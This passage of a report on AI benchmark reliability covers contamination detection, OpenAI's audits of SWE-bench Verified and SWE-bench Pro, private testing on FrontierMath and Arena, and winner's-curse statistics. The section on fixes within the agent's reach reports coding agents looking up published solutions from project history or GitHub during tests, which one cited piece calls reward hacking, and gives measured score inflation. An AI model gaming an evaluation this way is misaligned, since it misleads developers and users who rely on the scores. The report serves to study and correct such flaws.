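Models that reason at length before answering are even harder to audit. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, researchers turned two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, into reasoning models. They included half the questions from six benchmarks in the fine-tuning data, along with worked answers from a stronger model, and then ran ten detectors on both the included and the excluded questions.

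For the Qwen model, contamination raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. Several likelihood detectors identified the contamination with AUCs of around 0.73, and a detector that assumes knowledge of the training data reached 0.89. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on clean questions, and detection grew steadily worse as this training went on. The contaminated model kept most of its advantage, scoring 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same training. Further experiments suggested that detection worsened because of a common feature of reinforcement learning algorithms, which limits how far one update can move the model. Contamination remained detectable after training with a simpler algorithm that lacks this feature.

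In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions as a last step. Scores rose sharply, yet almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. One reason is that the auditor does not have the long chains of reasoning the model trained on. The other is that the model also became more confident on the half of the benchmark it had not seen, so the two halves looked alike. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same spillover in scores on MuSR. A detector that looks for memorised items will miss a model that has learned the benchmark's style, so a clean result for a reasoning model is only weak evidence that it was not contaminated.

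### Scores on fresh or reworded questions

Analysts can also estimate the effect of contamination from scores, without looking for traces of memory. They test a model on the original questions and on new ones of the same difficulty, and attribute the difference in scores to contamination. This works on closed models and gives the effect in percentage points, the unit that matters for a leaderboard.

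GSM1k is the example to follow for such comparisons, and its creators also matched it to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. Few benchmarks have a counterpart made this carefully, and if the new set is harder, an uncontaminated model will look contaminated. Even with over 1,200 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points for a model that scores 80%, so a gap of two or three points may be due to chance. Training on similar problems can also hide the gap.

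Rewording the existing questions takes much less work, but a contaminated model can pass this check too. In Singh's *LeakScale*, rewording barely reduced the gains from contamination, although the small models that recited MATH solutions did fail on reworded questions. A large drop in score after rewording is still good evidence of recitation.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 of them. In each task, a model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests written for the real fix. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination,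 and supports them with quite different evidence.

The evidence on faulty tests comes from 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned. One task in the Python tool Pylint requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer would have to guess.
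- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, would be flawed. That is well above the earlier estimate of 5 to 10% reported in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

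To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each of the 500 tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests for each task, and let it change tactics as it went. Other models judged how much each reply revealed and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in its prompts. All three models reproduced specific details of at least some tasks. Given a task number and part of a sentence, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact condition that the fix had added to Django, a web framework. Gemini produced another Django fix from the task number alone.

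The published examples vary in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The official fix deleted those lines, so they were in the code that every model receives at the start of the task. The quotation proves that Claude had seen Astropy's code, but not that it knew the fix. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence because the new line in it did not exist before the fix. Gemini could still have learned that line from a later copy of Django without seeing the benchmark. That would also count as exposure to the answer, but removing benchmark files from the training data would not have prevented it.

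Contamination raises the scores of models that have memorized the solution, and faulty tests increase that advantage by lowering the scores of models that solve the task as described. For example, a model that has memorized the real fix can give its function the name a faulty test expects, `get_annotation`. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The audit's best evidence that memorization changed a result comes from one of these tasks. Its hidden tests required a parameter that the description never asked for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django version had introduced it.

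If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. In the SWE-bench table that Vals AI has since archived, the entry in 17th place has 85.6%. Some of the top models must have passed tasks of this kind, but the scores do not show whether they had memorized the details or guessed them.

Other faults make tasks too easy. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several bug reports in SWE-bench Verified that spell out the official fix, down to the files to change. Any competent model will pass these tasks, whatever was in its training data. Xu and colleagues correct the scores statistically for luck, but this doesn't fix any of these faults.

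### Why memorisation does not give the size of the inflation

OpenAI concluded that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence establishes that exposure occurred but not how much it was worth. For n tasks, the inflation is

G = (1/n) · Σ (chance of solving task i with exposure − chance of solving it without)

A memory probe provides evidence that a model has seen a task, but doesn't estimate its chance of solving the task with or without that exposure. Suppose a probe recovers the fixes to 100 of the 500 tasks. The exposure adds nothing to the model's score if it could have solved all 100 anyway, and as much as 20 points if it could have solved none. With hints, the probe may also recover text that the model would not recall during an ordinary attempt. A model can also benefit from text that no prompt gets it to recite. OpenAI published examples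 of memorised tasks rather than a count, so even the upper limit on the score increase is unknown.

Answers that a model looks up during a test can inflate its score by much less than their number suggests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI had recommended. An automated auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up the published fix. Those solutions account for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but when Jain blocked access to the fixes, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73%. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up without that help. Counting every copied answer as inflation would have overstated the inflation by a factor of four.

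### Questions newer than the model

A test can avoid the need to detect contamination by using questions that did not exist when the model was trained. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives LiveBench as an example. It draws questions from recent sources, such as new competitions and papers, and scores the answers against a fixed key. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records their dates, so a tester can count only those published after a model's training cutoff. The dates can also expose contamination. In LiveCodeBench's results, the scores of DeepSeek's coding models dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, before solutions have had time to spread.

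Fresh questions are scarce. The 2025 AIME, one of the competitions MathArena uses, has only 30 problems across its two papers. If a model solves 80% of them, its score has a standard error of 7.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way. Running the model several times reduces the effect of randomness in its answers but adds no new problems. Combining several competitions helps more, but scores from different years then come from different papers, which may vary in difficulty.

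The tester also has to know the model's training cutoff. Lau and colleagues could not find one for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they could not be sure that even their 2026 texts were new to those models. A recently published problem may not be new either, since competition authors sometimes reuse old ideas. Even a new problem can end up in the training data of later models. A model built in 2026, for example, can be trained on LiveCodeBench's problems from 2024.

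Software engineering benchmarks can commission new tasks instead of waiting for them to appear. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its authors wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the authors never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a copy of the public code will not contain them. The agents work without internet access, and hand-written checks test what the program does rather than how it is written. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 led in May 2026 with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model. With 113 tasks, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4 points, so a 16-point lead is unlikely to be luck, though a 5-point lead could be.

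New tests can also stop being useful for reasons unrelated to leaks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of saturation in 60 benchmarks, meaning that the best models had similar scores. The analysis found saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old.

### Private questions and FrontierMath

Test questions should stay useful for longer if they are kept private. The tester runs each model and publishes only the scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, uses private benchmarks alongside public ones.

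However, running a private test on a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's servers, and the tester has to rely on the developer's terms for what happens to them. The tester does not send the answer key, but a developer that kept the questions could pay experts to solve them. Testers can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors. Engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. If a private test has the same proportion of faulty tasks, only the organisation that runs it can notice, so readers have to trust its competence and independence.

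The best-known dispute about a benchmark's independence from model developers concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It also announced a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold.

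No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can keep a promise not to train on a private test and still gain an advantage over rivals without access. If it can run the test as often as it likes, it can use the results to choose between checkpoints, prompts and amounts of computing power. The 50 withheld solutions allow only a rough check, because at a true score of 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 points.

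### SWE-bench Pro and its three parts

SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, combines public and private tasks. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* gives the numbers of tasks, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* covers the code repositories they come from.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see the tasks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone | Published |
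| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Scale AI | Not published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18, belonging to start-ups | Scale AI and its partners | Published |

Scale AI keeps the held-out tasks in reserve. If models improve on the public tasks but not on the held-out ones, Scale AI will know that the models have adapted to the test.

The best models scored below 25% when the benchmark launched. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on the public part reached 80.3% within eight months. Scale AI's own runs, which use standard software for every model, give lower figures. On 14 September 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* showed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in first place on both published parts, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the commercial ones.

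The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Contamination of the public tasks could explain it, but the commercial tasks come from different companies' code and may simply be harder. Testing a model too old to have trained on the public tasks would help to distinguish the two. If it shows the same gap, difficulty is the better explanation. The leader's identity also raises the question of ties again, since Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen the private tasks, but outsiders cannot check.

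### Fixes within the agent's reach

To limit training exposure, SWE-bench Pro used public projects chosen partly for their licences, which its designers expected to discourage commercial developers from training on the code. It did less to prevent agents from finding answers during the test. Some versions of the test environment contained the project's later history, including the fix, and an agent with internet access could download the fix from GitHub.

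Two groups measured the effect by running the same models with and without access. Jain, of the coding company Cursor, removed the project history and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who also hid answer files and disguised the task numbers.

| Model | Source | Fixes within reach | Fixes blocked |
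|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Daniel Vaughan | 78.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Daniel Vaughan | 50.0% | 49.1% |

The inflation varied widely between models. GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 29 points to 8. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Jain's test, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most in Jain's test, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

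It is hard to block models' access to solutions completely. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, hid project histories and blocked GitHub for the runs in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways to get the solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

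### Grading errors in SWE-bench Pro

Like its predecessor, SWE-Bench Pro also has faulty tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task asks for registration without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task's tests require a wrong answer because the project's code contained a mistake when the benchmark's makers copied it.

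OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks itself. An automatic filter picked out 286 for closer study. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The withdrawal came on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

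Zheng and colleagues corrected only 102 tasks, or 14%. They began with 119 reports from users and their own reviewers, and just three of their corrections concerned tests that were too lenient. OpenAI's engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in nearly 70 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Starting from reports probably explains much of the difference, because people complain when a test rejects a correct solution but have little reason to notice when it accepts an incorrect one.

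The most widely quoted error rate is higher than any of these. VentureBeat reported that the benchmark's tests wrongly passed or failed roughly a third of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve reported 8% false positives (bad solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (good solutions that failed). These add up to a third only if both are shares of all attempts. If they are shares of bad and good solutions respectively, as the terms usually imply, the overall error rate is between 8% and 25%. Datacurve published the audit to introduce DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, but the other audits support its general finding.

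Errors of this kind affect comparisons as well as individual scores. On the usual reading of Datacurve's rates, and if they apply equally to every model, a model that truly solves a share q of the tasks will have a reported score of

0.75·q + 0.08·(1 − q)

A model that solves 80% would score 62%, and one that solves 60% would score 48%, so a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 13. At these error rates, a model could not score above 75% without exposure to the published fixes. Scores of 80% and more therefore suggest that the error rates are lower for the best models, or that some of them benefited from those fixes.

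In October 2026 another team released a repaired edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Experts audited every task. Agents can reach only the model's endpoint over the network, and each solution is graded in a clean copy of the environment. These measures deal with faulty tests and fixes that agents look up, but they cannot remove the public projects' code from the training data of existing models.

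## Testing many private variants and publishing the best

Contamination requires a model to be exposed to the test material, but a developer can also raise a score without such exposure by having several variants scored privately and releasing the best one. Readers cannot correct for this selection if the developer does not say how many variants it tried. Most of what outsiders know about this hidden selection comes from Arena, where developers can enter unreleased models under code names.

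### The Llama 4 launch

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that entered about 150 Arena battles a day and asked both models in each one to identify themselves. Models under 27 code names answered that they were Llama or that Meta had trained them. A smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for image tasks found 16 more. The same method linked ten private models to Google and seven to Amazon, but none to a university laboratory.

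These counts are approximate. The model called kronus named Meta in 73 replies, but the evidence for two of the 27 is a single reply each, and another 14 private models never identified their developer. Most of the variants answered the question in a few words, while one called spider complimented the user on the question's directness and wrote a paragraph.

Companies were probably testing many private variants before the search for them began. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a ChatGPT model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Because a week is too short to develop a new model, Singh and colleagues infer that Google had been testing several variants at once.

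Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. In its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta reported an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which put it in second place, according to Singh and colleagues. Arena listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It was not the version Meta had put on Hugging Face.

In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected of developers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public inspection and promised to add the Hugging Face version. That version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which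 cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal.

Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied accusations that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

The 2nd and 32nd places went to two different models, one of which Meta had adapted to please people in conversation, so the gap between them does not measure what Meta gained by testing 27 variants. The 27 variants also may not all have been competing for the same place on the leaderboard, since Llama 4 was a family of three models.

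### Luck and real fit

Some of the gain from choosing the best variant is luck. Suppose a developer enters N variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each meets different voters and prompts. If the developer keeps the highest score, it will on average exceed the variant's true level by

expected excess = c(N) × standard error

where c(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the excess in Arena points for two standard errors.

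| Variants tested | c(N) | Standard error of 10 | Standard error of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 6 |

Each vote between two evenly matched models carries the same amount of statistical information, so the standard error of a model's score after n votes is 2/√n in log-odds. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Arena points, which makes the standard error about 347/√n points. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes, and one of 2.5 points to about 19,000.

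Because c(N) grows slowly, the gain from luck doesn't depend much on the exact number of variants. If only nine of Meta's 27 variants were candidates for the Maverick listing, c(N) would be 1.49, and the gain would still be three quarters as large as with all 27.

The rest of the gain is real, because variants are rarely equally good. Let σ_true be the standard deviation of the variants' true Arena strengths and σ_noise the standard error of each measured score. The chosen variant's score will then exceed the average variant's true strength by

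expected gain = c(N) × sqrt(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

and the share of this gain that reflects a true difference is

σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a spread of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use in an example. The noise in each measured score is about 6.3 points, and the top scorer is expected to lead the average variant by 42 points. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. If the developer releases that variant and new voters score it from scratch, its lead will tend to shrink to about 38 points.

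Those 38 points measure how well the variant suits Arena's voters on the prompts they enter. Some of that may come from better reasoning or fewer mistakes, which would help any user, and some from tone, length and layout. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there. If a developer's variants are equally capable and differ only in style, all of the real gain comes from style.

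### Simulated gains of 100, 50 and 11 points

The best-known estimate of the gain from private testing comes from a simulation in the preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, the researchers drew that many true scores from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and kept the highest, then averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The resulting graph shows a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants according to the main text, but 50 points for 20 variants according to an appendix.

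These figures cannot both describe one simulation, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. The abstract and slides of the version presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference give neither figure. The slides keep a different simulation, in which a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several variants.

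Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation contained nothing specific to Arena and that the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Both objections are correct, as the two incompatible figures illustrate. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same objections and describes a simulation of many identical entries in which the effect was about a tenth of the size claimed. Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

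Singh and colleagues' estimate of the luck component differs from Arena's by only a few points. At 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so the formula above gives an excess of 14 points for 50 identical variants. The formula assumes there are no ties, and allowing for them would bring the figure closer to Arena's. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 18 points for the same case because it replaces c(N) with sqrt(2 ln N), an upper limit on the average that is about a quarter too high when N is 50.

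The remaining disagreement is over σ_true, the spread in true skill among a developer's variants. Arena's simulation sets it to zero, which is also arbitrary and less realistic, since a developer has little reason to test 50 copies of the same model. The 11 points are a fair estimate of the gain from luck, but they leave out any gain from real differences between the variants.

### Two pairs of real entries

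To find out what happens on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered pairs of their own models, including two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals it had given them. It reported the scores as 1,069, plus or minus 27 points, and 1,054, plus or minus about 20. With that much uncertainty, two identical models would score at least 15 points apart more than a third of the time. Nobody disputes that a developer who can keep the better of two such scores will gain a little on average. In this case, the gain would have been about 8 points over picking one of the two at random.

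The other pair was two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of selection at Cohere, which develops the Aya models, and each slightly outperformed the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. If their standard errors were similar to those of the smaller models, the 38-point gap is two to three times what noise would typically produce, so at least some of it is probably real. A developer who chose between them by Arena score would gain 19 points on average over choosing at random.

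This pair is only weak evidence about σ_true. A 38-point gap between two random draws suggests a total spread of about 34 points, which lies between the two values implied by the preprint's simulation. However, the paper describes 1,097 and 1,059 as the extreme ends of the scores obtained. If the researchers picked them from a larger set of results, selection widened the gap, and it overstates the spread.

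For both pairs, neighbouring models on the leaderboard were about 4 points apart. If the same was true higher up the table, the 30 places between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick amounted to roughly 100 points. With 27 variants and a standard error of 10, luck would add about a fifth of that, so the customisation must account for most of the gap.

### Who receives the prompts and votes

A developer can see what users type in battles that include its model, so testing more variants brings in more data as well as more scores to choose from. When Cohere went from one variant on Arena to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

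Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The shares differed partly because some developers tested more private variants and Arena selected some models for battles more often. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while the figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena's removal of older models also contributed, since it affected open models more. Hosting also affected how much data a developer received. A developer that runs its own endpoint receives every prompt sent to its model, but one whose model runs on someone else's servers had to ask Arena for a share, which Arena's policy limited to 20% of the data involving that model.

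The 34% figures are maximums of noisy measurements. OpenAI's comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles on a single day, so its standard error is nearly 5 points. Companies with more models also had more chances of an unusually high day. This kind of luck could add several points, but it could not raise a figure from 3% to 34%.

Arena did not deny that it shows some models more often. It said that it favours the best models, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of the best. It disputed a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one counted only models with open-source licences and left out those, such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights can be downloaded under more restrictive terms. In their slides, Singh and colleagues attribute 61.4% of the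 data to proprietary models, which leaves 38.6% for all the others. If Arena's percentage measures the same thing, the two are about 2 points apart.

### Training on Arena data

Arena's prompts are useful for training partly because they recur. Among 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, an average of 20% each month were exact or near duplicates of others. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word. Although Arena has no fixed set of questions to leak, a developer with a large sample of one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's prompts.

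To estimate the value of such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether the gains carried over.

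| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the increase. The researchers consider the estimate conservative because they made little effort to tune the models and had less Arena data than the largest companies.

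LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena. ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. The objection is valid for the size of the gain on Arena. The increase is equivalent to about 200 Arena points by the Bradley-Terry formula, but only if human voters share GPT-4o's preferences, on ordinary prompts as well as hard ones. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from models that were not trained for this experiment, and a correlation across existing models can weaken once developers train specifically for one of the two tests.

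The experiment also doesn't show whether the improvement was specific to Arena. The flat MMLU scores show that the model gained no factual knowledge, but few people would expect practice at chatting to add any. A better check would be to have people rate the same models on conversations from outside Arena. If those ratings rose too, the Arena data would be good training material, and unequal access to it would give some companies better models as well as better scores.

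### Facts in dispute, and the purpose of a leaderboard

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity, and each side is partly right. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed practice that benefited a few companies. Arena pointed to a policy on unreleased models that it had published on 1 March 2024, and said that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

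However, Arena also promised that a future edition of the policy would state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing policy did not. According to a passage of the paper that Willison quotes, Cohere's researchers first learned that others were doing this in November 2024, when they asked Arena about a different matter. Cohere had never entered a private variant before then, and at least four of those it entered later were part of the study. All developers may therefore have been allowed to test multiple variants without all of them knowing it. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

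Other parts of the dispute don't depend on the numbers. Arena initially defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Willison replied that this misses the point, because the developer chooses which variant to release after seeing the scores. According to The Decoder, Arena also defended this selection, describing private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that best matches what users want and saying it is a good thing if this helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

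Arena's case is reasonable for someone choosing a chat assistant. Once enough fresh votes have come in, the score accurately describes how much Arena's visitors like the released model, regardless of how many private variants it beat. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain from picking the best variant a selection bias that persists however many votes come in. That description is misleading for the part of the gain that comes from choosing a better model, because the score would correctly estimate that model's strength on Arena.

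Their concern is stronger when people read an Arena score as evidence of something broader, such as general ability or which company does better research. A developer that picks a variant for its Arena score will tend to get one whose Arena score is high relative to its other abilities. If two companies' variants are equally good on average, but one company tests 27 and the other tests only one, the first will lead by about 38 points even after unlimited voting, assuming the spread of 20 points used earlier. That lead reflects a real difference between the two released models on Arena, but it is a poor guide to the companies' relative skill. Readers could partly adjust for this if they knew the number of variants and their scores, which is why Willison asked Arena to publish both beside any model in first place.

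### Arena's rules since 2025

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 still allows private testing. Under this policy, Arena gives an unreleased model an anonymous label and collects votes until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model. It also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. The table compares the policy with the main requests that Singh and colleagues made in 2025.

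| What the critics asked for | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permanent publication of every tested variant's score | Results of private tests go only to the developer, who can withdraw a model early. Tests of public models run to the end |
| Disclosure of how many variants a developer tested | Not required |
| A strict, published limit on variants per developer | No stated limit except Arena's capacity |
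| Battles chosen to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |

Arena went further than it had proposed in marking scores that luck might have inflated. In its 2025 reply, it planned to label a score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now labels the score of any anonymously tested model preliminary until the model has received "enough fresh votes" after its release, though the policy does not specify a number.

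It also does not specify whether the earlier votes continue to count. With 27 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner's score would start about 13 points too high. If Arena added 2,000 fresh votes to the 3,000 old ones, about 8 points of that excess would remain. If it discarded the old votes, the expected excess would fall to zero, but the score would have a standard error of nearly 8 points until more votes came in.

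The policy is much stricter about whether the model tested is the one released. Arena will publish a score at launch for a model that is so far available only on Arena if the developer publicly commits to a general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. A later edition of the policy keeps these rules and still allows developers to test multiple variants, but also requires that public access be global.

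Under these rules, Arena would have had grounds to remove the experimental Maverick from the leaderboard. But the rules don't stop a developer from testing 27 variants and releasing the highest-scoring one to everybody, because the tested model and the released model are then the same.

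## How much of first place is luck

A model can come first by luck even if every developer enters only one model and no model was trained on the test questions. Suppose three models are equally good and would each solve 75% of all tasks of a certain kind. On a short benchmark, each scores 74%, 75% or 76% with equal probability, independently of the others. Each model's score averages 75%, but the leaderboard puts the highest score first. The highest score is 76% in 19 cases out of 27, 75% in seven and 74% in one, so it averages about 75.7%, two thirds of a point above the winner's true level. The lowest score averages about 74.3%.

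This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the top score in a noisy ranking to overstate the winner's true level. The classic example is an auction for oil leases, in which the company that most overestimates a field's value tends to win the bidding. The arithmetic is the same as for the luck in testing many private variants, except that the competing scores are all public and belong to different developers. For N equally good models tested on the same tasks,

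expected excess = c(N) × standard error × sqrt(1 − ρ)

where c(N) is the constant from the earlier table (0.85 for three models) and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. The correlation reduces the excess because an easy set of tasks raises every score and gives no model an advantage. For three models with a true score of 75% on 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the excess is about 1.2 points.

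The excess shrinks quickly when one model is clearly better. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with independent results on 500 tasks. When their true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the expected excess was less than a hundredth of a point. The winner's curse therefore matters most on leaderboards where several top models are close together.

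### Why separate error bars are not enough

A 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above a model's true score if the reader chose the model before seeing the results. But a reader who looks up the leader has chosen it because its score was high. If ten equally good models have independent errors, the leader's interval has a 22% chance (1 − 0.975^10) of lying entirely above its true score.

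Separate intervals for each model's score also don't show which model is best. Calling the leader of a table with 173 entries the best requires knowing that it beats the 172 others, and each comparison adds a chance of error. Checking by eye whether two intervals overlap doesn't help either, because when two models are scored on the same tasks, the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score.

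Even a very large benchmark may not separate models ranked next to each other. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Kotawala counted a pair as unresolved if the test had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size observed. Four of the nine adjacent pairs were unresolved, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

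### Estimating the inflation by resampling

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse from a leaderboard's own results, using a method called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). They treat the published benchmark as if it were the whole population of tasks, draw smaller benchmarks from it, and measure how far the winners of those overstate their scores on the full one. The steps are:

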